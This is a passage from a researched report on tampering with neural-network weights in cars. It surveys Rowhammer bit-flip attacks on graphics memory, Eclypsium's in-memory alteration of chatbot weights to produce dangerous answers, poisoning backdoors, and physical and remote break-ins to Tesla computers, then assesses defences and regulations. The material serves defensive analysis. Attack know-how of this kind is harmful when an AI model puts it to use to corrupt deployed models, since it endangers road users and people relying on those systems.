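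Only certain memory cells can flip, so the attacker has to find the weak ones in the victim's own memory and then get the computer to place the right part of the network there. In 2025, researchers found 16 flips per gigabyte on one NVIDIA graphics card. At that rate, an 8-bit network the size of METEOR, with roughly 430 million bits, would occupy less than one weak cell on average. Lin, Qu and colleagues later found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of card, which would raise that to nearly 6,000. Even then, only about one bit in 75,000 would be in a weak cell, so any particular bit the attacker wants to flip would rarely be in one unless the attacker controls where the weights are stored.

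### From damaged classifiers to control of the computer

In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan gave the first full demonstration of an attack on networks with 8-bit weights. They used Rowhammer on a desktop computer without ECC to flip chosen bits in image and speech classifiers as they ran. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits, depending on the network, reduced accuracy to roughly the level of random guessing. This showed that an attacker could flip a chosen set of bits in real memory, not only in a software copy, though the computer used an older generation of memory.

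*GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, extended the attack to graphics processors, which run most large networks. The researchers found eight bit flips across four memory banks, or sections, of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. According to Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, corrupting floating-point weights on this card could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

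ECC was off in that experiment. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA pointed out that the researchers had found that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". NVIDIA recommended that customers turn it on.

*GDDRHammer* (2026) raised the number of bit flips on the same type of card to about 95 per bank. It used them to take control of the whole computer rather than to damage a model, by corrupting the tables the graphics processor uses to track which memory belongs to which program. The attack worked only when the machine's IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. Two other attacks from 2026, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, had the same aim, and *GPUBreach* worked with the IOMMU on. ECC was still enough to stop all three.

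The Toronto group then defeated ECC as well. On four NVIDIA cards, Lin, Qu and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. These included 387 pairs of flips close enough together that ECC could detect but not correct them, and two groups of three that it would miss. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because a cloud provider controlled the other cards. With ECC on, they caused 94 detected errors and one silent corruption on the A6000, and used such errors to gain full control of the host computer.

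| Attack | Hardware | Flips found or used | What the attacker achieved | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepHammer* (2020) | Desktop computer | 2 to 24 chosen flips per network | Classifiers reduced to guessing | Absent |
| *GPUHammer* (2025) | NVIDIA RTX A6000 | 8 (16 per gigabyte) | A model's accuracy cut from 80% to under 1% | Off |
| *GDDRHammer* (2026) | NVIDIA RTX A6000 | 758 per gigabyte | Control of the computer | Off |
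| *GPUThor* (2026) | Four NVIDIA workstation cards | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | Crashes and control of the computer | On for the final attack, on the A6000 |

For someone who wants to alter weights directly, the 94 detected errors matter more than the single silent one, because each detected error stops every program on the card and leaves the card unusable until a reset. In a car, the perception computer would fail this way about once an hour, which is dangerous but very hard to overlook. The corrupted data stays usable for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops. METEOR needs about 70 milliseconds to process one set of camera images, so the card would usually stop before a corrupted network finished processing a single set.

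Control of the computer is the more serious outcome, because an attacker who has it can rewrite any number of weights without hammering them one bit at a time. An intruder who lacks permission to change the model might use Rowhammer to get it. On the A6000 with ECC on, this took about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. A private car driven an hour a day would need about three months to provide four days of computing time, unless its computer keeps running while the car is parked.

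Lin, Qu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to issue a new security notice.

### Rewriting weights after the computer has checked them

Eclypsium described attacks that work through the firmware and software of the computer that runs the model, according to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. CNN covered this research in October 2026, although the headline of its story, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), suggests a hardware fault like Rowhammer.

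International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation of the weakness. A computer may verify the weights as it loads them, but a component with enough privileges can change them in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed", so that the computer runs a different model from the one it verified.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium on an NVIDIA platform. In one, remotely altered weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The attacks took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything had changed.

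An attacker with this access can overwrite whole weights, so the number of altered bits matters little. ECC does not protect against this, because it guards against data that changes without being written. When privileged software writes a new value, the memory stores check bits that match it.

Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA partnered with Eclypsium on the demonstration. But 何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks these routes. Both statements can be true if the demonstration assumes a computer on which that protection is missing or has already failed. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the problem, though two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings.

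The result is relevant to cars because a car's computer also checks files, loads them into memory and then runs for hours. But the demonstrations involved chatbots on machines that were already compromised. They confirm that an intruder with high privileges can quickly alter weights, without showing how such an intruder would get into a car.

### The memory and processors in cars

None of these attacks ran on a car's driving computer. Many such computers, including those based on NVIDIA's Drive Orin processor, use LPDDR, a low-power memory also common in phones. Lin, Qu and colleagues cite two studies, from 2018 and 2022, that used Rowhammer on LPDDR, so at least some LPDDR is vulnerable. Those studies attacked consumer devices, not vehicles, and did not target neural networks. The recent experiments may be more relevant to some cars, since people who took apart Tesla's fourth-generation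 driving computer found GDDR6 chips, the same type of memory as in the A6000.

A car isn't necessarily vulnerable because it uses the same type of memory as hardware that has been attacked successfully. *GPUThor* caused bit flips on four cards from one NVIDIA generation, but none on the newer GDDR6 cards tested or on cards with two other kinds of graphics memory. The processor matters too. When Chen and colleagues tried the standard method on desktop computers with DDR4 memory and recent Intel processors, it caused no usable flips on the two newest designs. Their own method caused about 1,000 to 2,300 per minute on those machines. A computer that resists one method may therefore be vulnerable to a better one. A successful attack on a graphics card is also weak evidence that a Tesla is vulnerable, and finding out would require tests on the vehicle's own computer.

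All the graphics-card attacks also assume that the attacker can already run a program on the card, which in a car would normally require a break-in.

### What researchers have reached inside cars

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, went furthest towards controlling a car through its driving computer. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the group reported that it had remotely gained root access (full administrative control) to the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance, and had then steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla had fixed the weakness by publication. The group did not need to alter the network's weights to steer the car, which supports the earlier objection that an intruder with this access has simpler options.

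In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented *Back in the Driver's Seat*, which described an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer that required physical access. A very brief drop in the supply voltage made the computer skip a security check, which gave them root access. They could then extract code, cryptographic keys and user data, and they recovered a video that a previous owner had deleted. The equipment reportedly cost about 600 euros.

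The Berlin team showed that someone with a board on a workbench can read what Tesla tries to keep secret. Reading a model and changing it are different achievements:

- Reading the weights gives an attacker the complete knowledge that most of the selection methods assume.
- Changing the weights requires write access on the victim's own car. To last, the change must also survive a restart, when the computer may check its files again.

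Root access would in principle allow both, at least until the next restart. But the team did not report altering a network, and nobody has shown that a Tesla would start up and drive with a network Tesla had not approved.

Breier and Hou note that the first person to carry out such an attack may need weeks or months to find the right moment for a fault, while later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. They say voltage-fault equipment starts at tens of dollars. Yet two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, automatically rate the feasibility of any attack that needs physical access as "very low". An engineer using either method would give the Berlin attack the same rating as a physical attack on a far better protected computer.

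Hacking contests provide more regular evidence of remote and local access. Pwn2Own's organisers pay for working attacks on fully updated products. At the March 2023 contest, the French company Synacktiv broke into a Tesla's infotainment system and its gateway, which connects the car's internal networks. In March 2024 it won again by attacking a control unit, which let it send messages on the car's internal network. In January 2026 it gained root access to a Tesla infotainment system through the USB port. Contestants generally work on components on a bench, and none of these entries altered a perception network.

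A Tesla's infotainment computer is separate from its driving computer, so hacking the first is only a possible first step towards the weights. The hacking contests do show that skilled teams keep finding new ways into the car, even though Tesla takes security seriously and pays for reports of flaws.

### Cars that already run replaced models

Some openpilot users routinely change the network that drives their car. The driving models are ordinary files in a public repository, and owners have access to the device that runs them. *sunnypilot*, a modified version of openpilot maintained by volunteers, has a menu that lets the driver choose among driving models.

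The owner makes this change openly and usually wants the car to drive better, so it is not weight tampering in the harmful sense. But it shows on public roads that a car can run weights that didn't ship with its software, and that the rest of the system will act on their output. An attacker who persuaded owners to install a doctored model would not need Rowhammer, a voltage fault or a break-in.

The harm a tampered openpilot model could do depends on the remaining safeguards. The panda device still limits openpilot's steering and acceleration commands unless the user has changed that software too, and the driver is supposed to be watching. But the panda's limits don't depend on whether the lane the car is drifting into is empty.

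Openness also helps defenders, because anyone can compare a model file with the published one, and many users would notice and discuss a model that drives badly. A Tesla owner has no comparable way to check the car's network.

### A disputed bit flip in a Toyota

The best-known claim that a flipped bit caused a fatal crash predates neural networks in cars. After many reports of Toyotas accelerating by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the cars' electronic throttle control. In 2011, NASA reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents. It added that this did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could prove such complex electronics free of errors.

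In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury considered the crash of a 2005 Camry that killed one woman and injured another. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code for much longer than NASA could. He told the jury that one flipped bit in working memory could stop a software task that set the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. The throttle might then stay open while the checks meant to close it were not running. According to Barr, NASA had believed that the memory had error correction, but the 2005 Camry's did not.

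The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota continued to deny that its electronics were at fault. Barr had shown how the crash could have happened, and tests on a Camry supported the claim that stopping the task could leave the throttle open. Nobody could produce the flipped bit. If it existed, it was in working memory and disappeared when the car lost power.

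The case is therefore a weak precedent for weight tampering, because it concerned conventional control software, the alleged bit flip was accidental, and the technical question remains open. It is more useful as a warning about evidence, since two groups of experts studied the same system in detail and reached different conclusions, partly because they had different information about its memory. A dispute about a perception network would probably be harder to resolve, because experts can trace what a throttle routine does when one of its tasks stops more easily than they can trace a fault through a network.

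### No documented case on the road

As of December 2026, no one has publicly documented a case of malicious changes to the weights of a perception network in a vehicle on the road, but such tampering could have happened without being noticed.

An investigator would need the raw sensor data from before the crash, the exact version of the network the car was supposed to run, and ideally a copy of the car's memory. Cars often keep only short or compressed recordings. A severe crash can cut the power, which erases working memory. If the attacker changed a file, a routine software update may have overwritten it before anyone became suspicious.

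Replaying the recording through a trusted copy of the network can also be inconclusive, because compression changes the image slightly and different processors round numbers differently. If the car missed a pedestrian that the trusted copy scores at 0.37, against a threshold of 0.35, rounding or compression could explain the difference. A score of 0.9 over dozens of frames would be much stronger evidence that the car had run different weights.

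The replay test fails if the attacker altered the model before its release, because the maker's reference copy contains the same change. The copy repeats the mistake, and every checksum matches. Investigators would have to compare the released model with a version from earlier in training, but retraining changes most of the weights anyway. They could find that the released network is unusually bad at detecting, say, people with a certain bag, but be unable to tell whether someone planned this or the training images included too few such people.

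Investigators are also unlikely to check the weights for tampering when something ordinary, such as darkness, could explain the crash. Most crashes in which perception fails will have an ordinary explanation, as the one in Tempe did.

The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has crudely damaged the networks of a large fleet, because thousands of cars would have failed in the same way within days. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has made a selective change to a single car, because the resulting failure might look like an ordinary miss and the change might disappear at the next restart.

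## How well protective measures work

Most protective measures act at a single point between the developer's computer and the car's brakes. A signature check can catch an altered file but not a bit that later flips in memory. Error-correcting memory can fix that bit, but it doesn't protect against a model that someone altered before release.

### Signatures and secure start-up

To sign a model file, the developer computes a hash, a checksum that changes if any bit of the file changes. The developer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The car holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If someone alters a single weight while the file is being sent to the car, verification fails and the car can reject the file.

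Secure start-up applies the same check every time the computer starts. A small program stored permanently in the chip verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. This protects the weights only if the chain extends to the model file. A car that verifies its operating system but loads its model unchecked would still run tampered weights.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is current. An attacker could reinstall an older signed model with a known weakness, unless the car refuses versions older than the one it already has. UNECE's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), lists software downgrades among the threats that carmakers must consider.

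The developer's signature also doesn't cover a file after the car's computer converts it for its own graphics processor. To detect tampering, the computer would have to record a hash of the converted file in protected storage and check the file against it at each start.

Someone with physical access may be able to make the computer skip the check, as the Berlin team did with a brief voltage drop on a Tesla board. Breier and Hou point out that one fault is enough if it hits the decision to accept a program or an update. Safety hardware doesn't necessarily prevent this. Some safety-critical chips run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, but researchers have successfully attacked chips of this type with the highest automotive safety rating.

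Even a perfect signature check can't help if someone altered the model before the developer signed it, because the signature proves only who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Regulation No. 155 lists this threat separately, as software manipulated beforehand "although the update process is intact", but it prescribes secure update procedures, the same measure as for a forged update. Those procedures would still deliver the altered model to every car.

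A carmaker can detect a model swapped between training and signing by recording the file's hash as soon as training ends and comparing it with the hash of the file that reaches the signing computer. Any deliberate change in between, such as compressing the model, needs its own record. The comparison would not catch a backdoor from poisoned training images, because the backdoor would already be in the first recorded version. When a supplier delivers a finished model, the carmaker has to rely on the supplier's records and its own tests.

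### Error-correcting memory

Common ECC adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, using 12.5% more memory. The check bits make any two valid 72-bit words differ in at least four bits. After one flip, a word differs from the original in one bit and from every other valid word in at least three, so the hardware can restore the original. After two flips, the word may differ from several valid words by two bits each, so the hardware detects the error but can't correct it, and raises an alarm.

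Three bit flips are more dangerous because they can leave the word only one bit away from a different valid word. The hardware then "corrects" it to that wrong word and raises no alarm.

In their driving simulations, Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in the same 32-bit weight, so both flips would fall in the same ECC word. In a car with active ECC, flips like these in memory should raise an alarm as soon as the computer reads the weight. The simulations included no such alarm, so their hazard rates apply to a car without ECC, or to an attack that edits the model file, which ECC can't detect.

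Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also flipped two bits per attack, but the bits could be in different weights. If the two bits were in different words, ECC would correct both and the car would drive normally.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory works well against the most damaging single flip, a change to the top exponent bit. An attacker needs at least three flips in one memory word to get past ECC undetected. Lin, Qu and colleagues found that such groups of flips are rare on graphics cards, so an attacker would have great difficulty using them to change a particular weight in a particular way.

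### Checking the weights while the car drives

A car can also detect changes in memory by repeatedly hashing the weights and comparing each hash with a trusted value. Unlike ECC, this detects weights that privileged software has overwritten.

The time needed to check a network's weights by hashing them depends on the size of the network and the hashing speed. The weights of Supercombo, openpilot's main network, take up 23 MB, so one check takes 23 milliseconds at 1 GB per second. If a check starts every second, altered weights can remain in use for about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels up to 14 metres. Checking ten times a second would cut this distance to less than 2 metres, but hashing would then take up 23% of one processor core's time. At that rate, a network with four times as many weights would need almost all of the core's time.

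Checking the weights every second can prevent some crashes but not all. In simulations by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, a change that made the car swerve right took it out of its lane after 1.3 seconds on average. In the worst case, a check every second would detect the change about 0.3 seconds before the average lane departure, and the car would then need another way to steer. The interval hardly matters for a tampered file already in place at start-up, since the first check should find it before the car moves.

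The car could check the most influential weights more often than the rest. Hashing 1% of Supercombo would take about a quarter of a millisecond, so the car could do it before every camera frame. An attacker who knew which weights the car checked less often would tamper with those, so the car would still need the full check.

Repeated hashing has two important weaknesses:

- The check has to read the copy of the weights that the network actually uses. A graphics processor has its own memory, and hashing the file on disk or a second copy in main memory would miss a change there.
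- An intruder with full control of the computer could disable the check or replace the trusted value. To prevent this, a separate security chip has to run the check, or at least hold the trusted value and stop the car from driving if no valid result arrives.

### Limiting extreme values inside the network

Some protections are meant to limit the damage from altered weights without finding them. Schmedding and colleagues tested one called Ranger on Learning by Cheating, the research agent that drives without safety checks. They ran the intact network in cloudy weather and recorded the smallest and largest values its layers produced. During later drives, Ranger replaced any value outside this range with the nearest limit.

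They examined four altered versions of the network in detail, each with a fault in a different layer.

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

The agent has 40 of these layers, so layers 37 and 38 are close to the output. After a fault in an earlier layer, the remaining layers can still combine the limited value with many correct ones. Few layers remain to compensate for a fault near the end, and Schmedding and colleagues explain that the limit itself then serves as the output, which can be far from the right answer. A steering point at the edge of its normal range is plausible on a sharp bend but can cause a crash on a straight road.

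The team set Ranger's limits using only data from cloudy weather. The improvement was clearest in those conditions, but Ranger also reduced the harm in rain, at sunset and on wet roads. The four faults in the table are too few to show how often range restriction would work across a whole network, and the team didn't test it on openpilot.

The method works best against flips in top exponent bits. It is less effective against sign flips, which leave a weight's size unchanged, and the one-flip backdoor described earlier, which only doubles a weight. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) ruined two handwritten-digit classifiers while keeping every altered weight within the network's original range.

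### Protecting only the influential bits

Galil and colleagues used their ranking of influential weights for defence as well as attack. They suggest storing several copies of the most important sign bits and taking a majority vote, or giving those bits stronger error correction than the rest. Storing two extra copies of every sign bit in ResNet-50 would take about 6 MB, while storing them for only 1% of the weights would take about 60 kB.

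To test their choice of weights, the researchers protected the highest-ranked ones and then ran the 2019 search attack with up to ten bit flips. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each image classifier lost.

| Classifier | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44% |
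| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 41% | 0.2% |

Protecting 250 weights in ResNet-50 more than halved the damage. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy with 1% of its weights protected, so Galil and colleagues exaggerate when they write that this level of protection "nullifies the attack on every model". MobileNet-V2 is a small network for devices with limited computing power, so a compact driving network might also need more protection than the larger classifiers did.

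The test covers only attacks that ruin a classifier's overall accuracy. The narrow attacks by Bai, Li and their colleagues change last-layer weights that have little effect on ordinary images, so a ranking based on overall damage could easily leave those weights unprotected. A carmaker that wants to prevent missed cyclists would have to rank weights by their effect on cyclist detection, and repeat this for every other type of error it considers dangerous.

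Galil and colleagues also found ways around two other proposed defences. *DeepNcode* stores each weight as a longer code and replaces a damaged code with the nearest valid one. An attacker who can observe the decoded values can flip enough bits to produce a valid code for a weight of the opposite sign. The other defence multiplies every stored weight by a constant *c* and divides by *c* before use, which shrinks errors that add a fixed amount. It has no effect on a sign flip, because −*cw*/*c* is still −*w*.

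### Second sensors and plausibility checks

If altered weights get past all these measures, the rest of the car can still prevent a crash. A second sensor with its own network offers the most direct protection against missed objects. Suppose a camera network misses 5% of pedestrians, a lidar network misses 4%, and the misses are independent. A car that accepts detections from either sensor then misses only 0.2% of pedestrians. If someone alters the camera network so that it misses every pedestrian, the car still detects 96% of them, though it misses 20 times as many as before.

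Real misses by the two sensors aren't fully independent, because darkness and distance can make a pedestrian harder for both to detect. Cross-checking gives no protection if the attacker can alter both networks. Regulation No. 155 mentions "correlating the data from different sources" only as an option that could help against manipulated sensor data.

Another protection is to run the same network on a second computer. If both computers process the same image and their outputs disagree, the weights on one of them may have changed. Schmedding and colleagues cite earlier work that improved the research agent's resilience by duplicating computation, but this required extra hardware. Duplication works against memory faults, which are unlikely to affect both copies in the same way, but not against a tampered file that both computers load.

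Plausibility checks can catch crude damage without a second network. For example, a car can reject bounding boxes that cover most of the camera image, or an object that jumps 20 metres between frames. These checks are weak against small or selective changes, as were openpilot's planner alerts. Schmedding and colleagues conclude that such general checks miss some wrong outputs, and recommend adding checks designed for the specific network.

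One possible check is to compare the network's outputs with each other. Supercombo predicts both a path and lane lines, so a path that crosses a lane line without a reason is suspicious. This check could catch a fault in the layers that produce only the path. It might miss a fault in the shared early layers, because such a fault might shift the path and the lane lines together, so they would still agree.

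### Stopping safely after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe way to respond. In a car with driver assistance, the system can return control to the driver, who may need a second or more to react. A driverless car has to continue on a backup system, pull over or stop where it is.

Hard braking after every alarm would create the same danger as a phantom obstacle. In the earlier example of two cars travelling one second apart at 50 km/h, a sudden stop led to a rear-end collision. If the front car instead slows at 2 m/s², a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react can still avoid a collision by braking at about 2.3 m/s².

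The gentle stop takes 48 metres and about seven seconds, during which the car needs to detect pedestrians without relying on the suspect network. It therefore needs a backup that doesn't share the altered weights, such as a simple geometric check of lidar points or a smaller network in separate memory. The integrity alarm alone triggers only the gentle stop, but the car can brake hard if the backup detects something directly ahead.

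Some safety responses can make phantoms worse. The car might keep an object at its last known position for another second after the detector suddenly loses it, to protect a pedestrian who is still there. A phantom that appears for 0.3 seconds would then cause 1.3 seconds of braking. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would slow by 33 km/h instead of 8 km/h, with a much greater risk of a rear-end collision.

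Attackers could also trigger the alarm on purpose. Someone who can't control Rowhammer precisely enough to hide a pedestrian may still cause errors that ECC detects, and each one could force the car to stop. Reloading the weights from a verified file would let the car recover from some of these errors, though recovery would take longer if the graphics card needed a full reset. The car should also record each alarm, because frequent ECC errors on one vehicle could be the only trace of a failed attack.

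### A memory protection that delays other programs

Recent DDR5 chips can defend against Rowhammer better than the early countermeasures in DDR4 by counting how often each row is activated. When a count reaches a limit, the memory sends an alert, pauses normal access and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits can flip.

This defence can disrupt programs that have to finish on time. *JENGA* (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack that uses the defence's counters to slow another program. Refreshing a row raises that row's counter, so an attacker can bring many neighbouring rows to just below the limit, then push one of them over it. The resulting refresh pushes the next row over the limit, and the alerts continue from row to row while the victim's program tries to use the memory.

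The attacker needs no special privileges and never touches the victim's data. In simulations, the attack delayed programs by up to 200% of the longest running time engineers would normally allow. When the researchers set all the counters to just below the limit, running times increased by up to 249%, though programs that rarely used the memory were hardly affected.

The percentages are less alarming for a large perception network than for a short control program. In the simulated memory, each refresh caused a delay of at most 365 nanoseconds, and one section of memory had 65,536 rows. A chain of alerts through the whole section would therefore add about 24 milliseconds. METEOR would take roughly a third longer to produce its output, and a car at 50 km/h would travel another 0.3 metres in the added time. But a control program that has to finish within 5 milliseconds would miss its deadline.

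The experiment used a simple computer with one processor core, no cache and no operating system. Abgrall and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could work out the counter values and allow for the memory's routine refreshes. They expect the attack to work on more complex computers but haven't tested this. They provide a formula for the longest possible delay, which a carmaker can use to leave enough time in the schedule and keep the protection switched on. Keeping it on is better than disabling it, since a late output is usually less dangerous than an undetected change to the weights.

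### What regulations and standards require

UN Regulations No. 155, on cybersecurity, and No. 156, on software updates, set binding rules for new vehicle types in the countries that apply them, which don't include the United States. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, matches No. 155 with the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 and No. 156 with ISO 24089.

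| Document | Version and status | Relevance to model files |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Supplement 3, in force since 10 January 2025 | Carmakers must assess risks, protect software and data in the vehicle, secure updates and monitor for attacks |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Revised version (the 01 series) adopted | Carmakers must protect updates against forgery and alteration, and identify software versions |
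| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 edition, voluntary | Describes how to analyse threats and rate risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 edition, voluntary | Covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles |

Regulation No. 155 covers model files under its rules on "vehicle data/code", which require access controls, although it never mentions neural networks, weights or Rowhammer. Carmakers must also manage risks from suppliers and consider any relevant threat that the regulation doesn't list. A carmaker that uses neural networks for perception would therefore find it hard to justify leaving weight tampering out of its risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't require it to hash the weights during driving or use ECC.

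The approval authority checks the carmaker's documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on high risks. The carmaker must monitor vehicles on the road, report at least once a year and provide data for investigating attacks. UNECE doesn't specify which data, so a carmaker could meet the requirement with network and access logs, without the raw camera images and copy of the weights that investigators would need most.

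According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, changes to Regulation No. 155 were still proposals in May 2026. They mainly concerned vehicles built in several stages, separately approved components, and attacks through operators of driverless fleets. None of the listed proposals dealt specifically with AI models.

Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, summarizes Regulation No. 156 on software updates and lists two requirements that directly affect model files. Carmakers must ensure that updates are authentic and unaltered, and must protect the software identification numbers stored in the vehicle. itemis, a software company, adds that the carmaker must assess whether each update changes anything covered by the vehicle's approval. A new perception model could make such a change even if the program code stays the same.

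GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations has adopted the 01 series of amendments to No. 156. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document clarifying the new version says it requires an identification number for each approval an update affects, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system. These numbers help inspectors establish which version a car should be running. But a tampered model can carry the same number as the genuine one, so detecting altered weights requires a hash or signature of the file.

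Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what needs protection, trace possible attack paths, and rate each path by its impact and feasibility. They can choose the rating method. Two of the standard's example methods automatically give physical attacks the lowest rating. Breier and Hou show that a third can give an electromagnetic attack on a start-up or update check any of the four possible ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether someone has already published the technique. For an attack with major impact, the risk score then ranges from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

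Breier and Hou propose that engineers not assume a component resists physical attacks until they have evidence that it does. Depending on the risk, a reasoned argument may be enough, or the supplier may have to provide documents or test results. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification that develops the standard's assurance levels, was close to publication when they wrote in 2026. SAE J3101-4, also from 2026, lists countermeasures against fault injection that manufacturers can consider.

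ISO/PAS 8800 addresses safety rather than security. Its scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by random hardware errors in AI components, so a carmaker that follows it should consider accidental bit flips in the weights. Many protections against those flips, such as ECC, also make deliberate ones harder. But an engineer can accept a random fault because it is extremely rare, and that reasoning fails if an attacker can cause the same fault on purpose. The carmaker therefore needs to include the dangerous faults from its safety analysis in its security analysis and consider who could cause them.

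The UN has also been preparing a separate regulation for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs describes a June 2026 text that numbers it 185 and includes requirements for fallback responses and data recording. These could matter as much for weight tampering as the cybersecurity rules, since they affect what a driverless car does after an alarm and what evidence remains after a crash.
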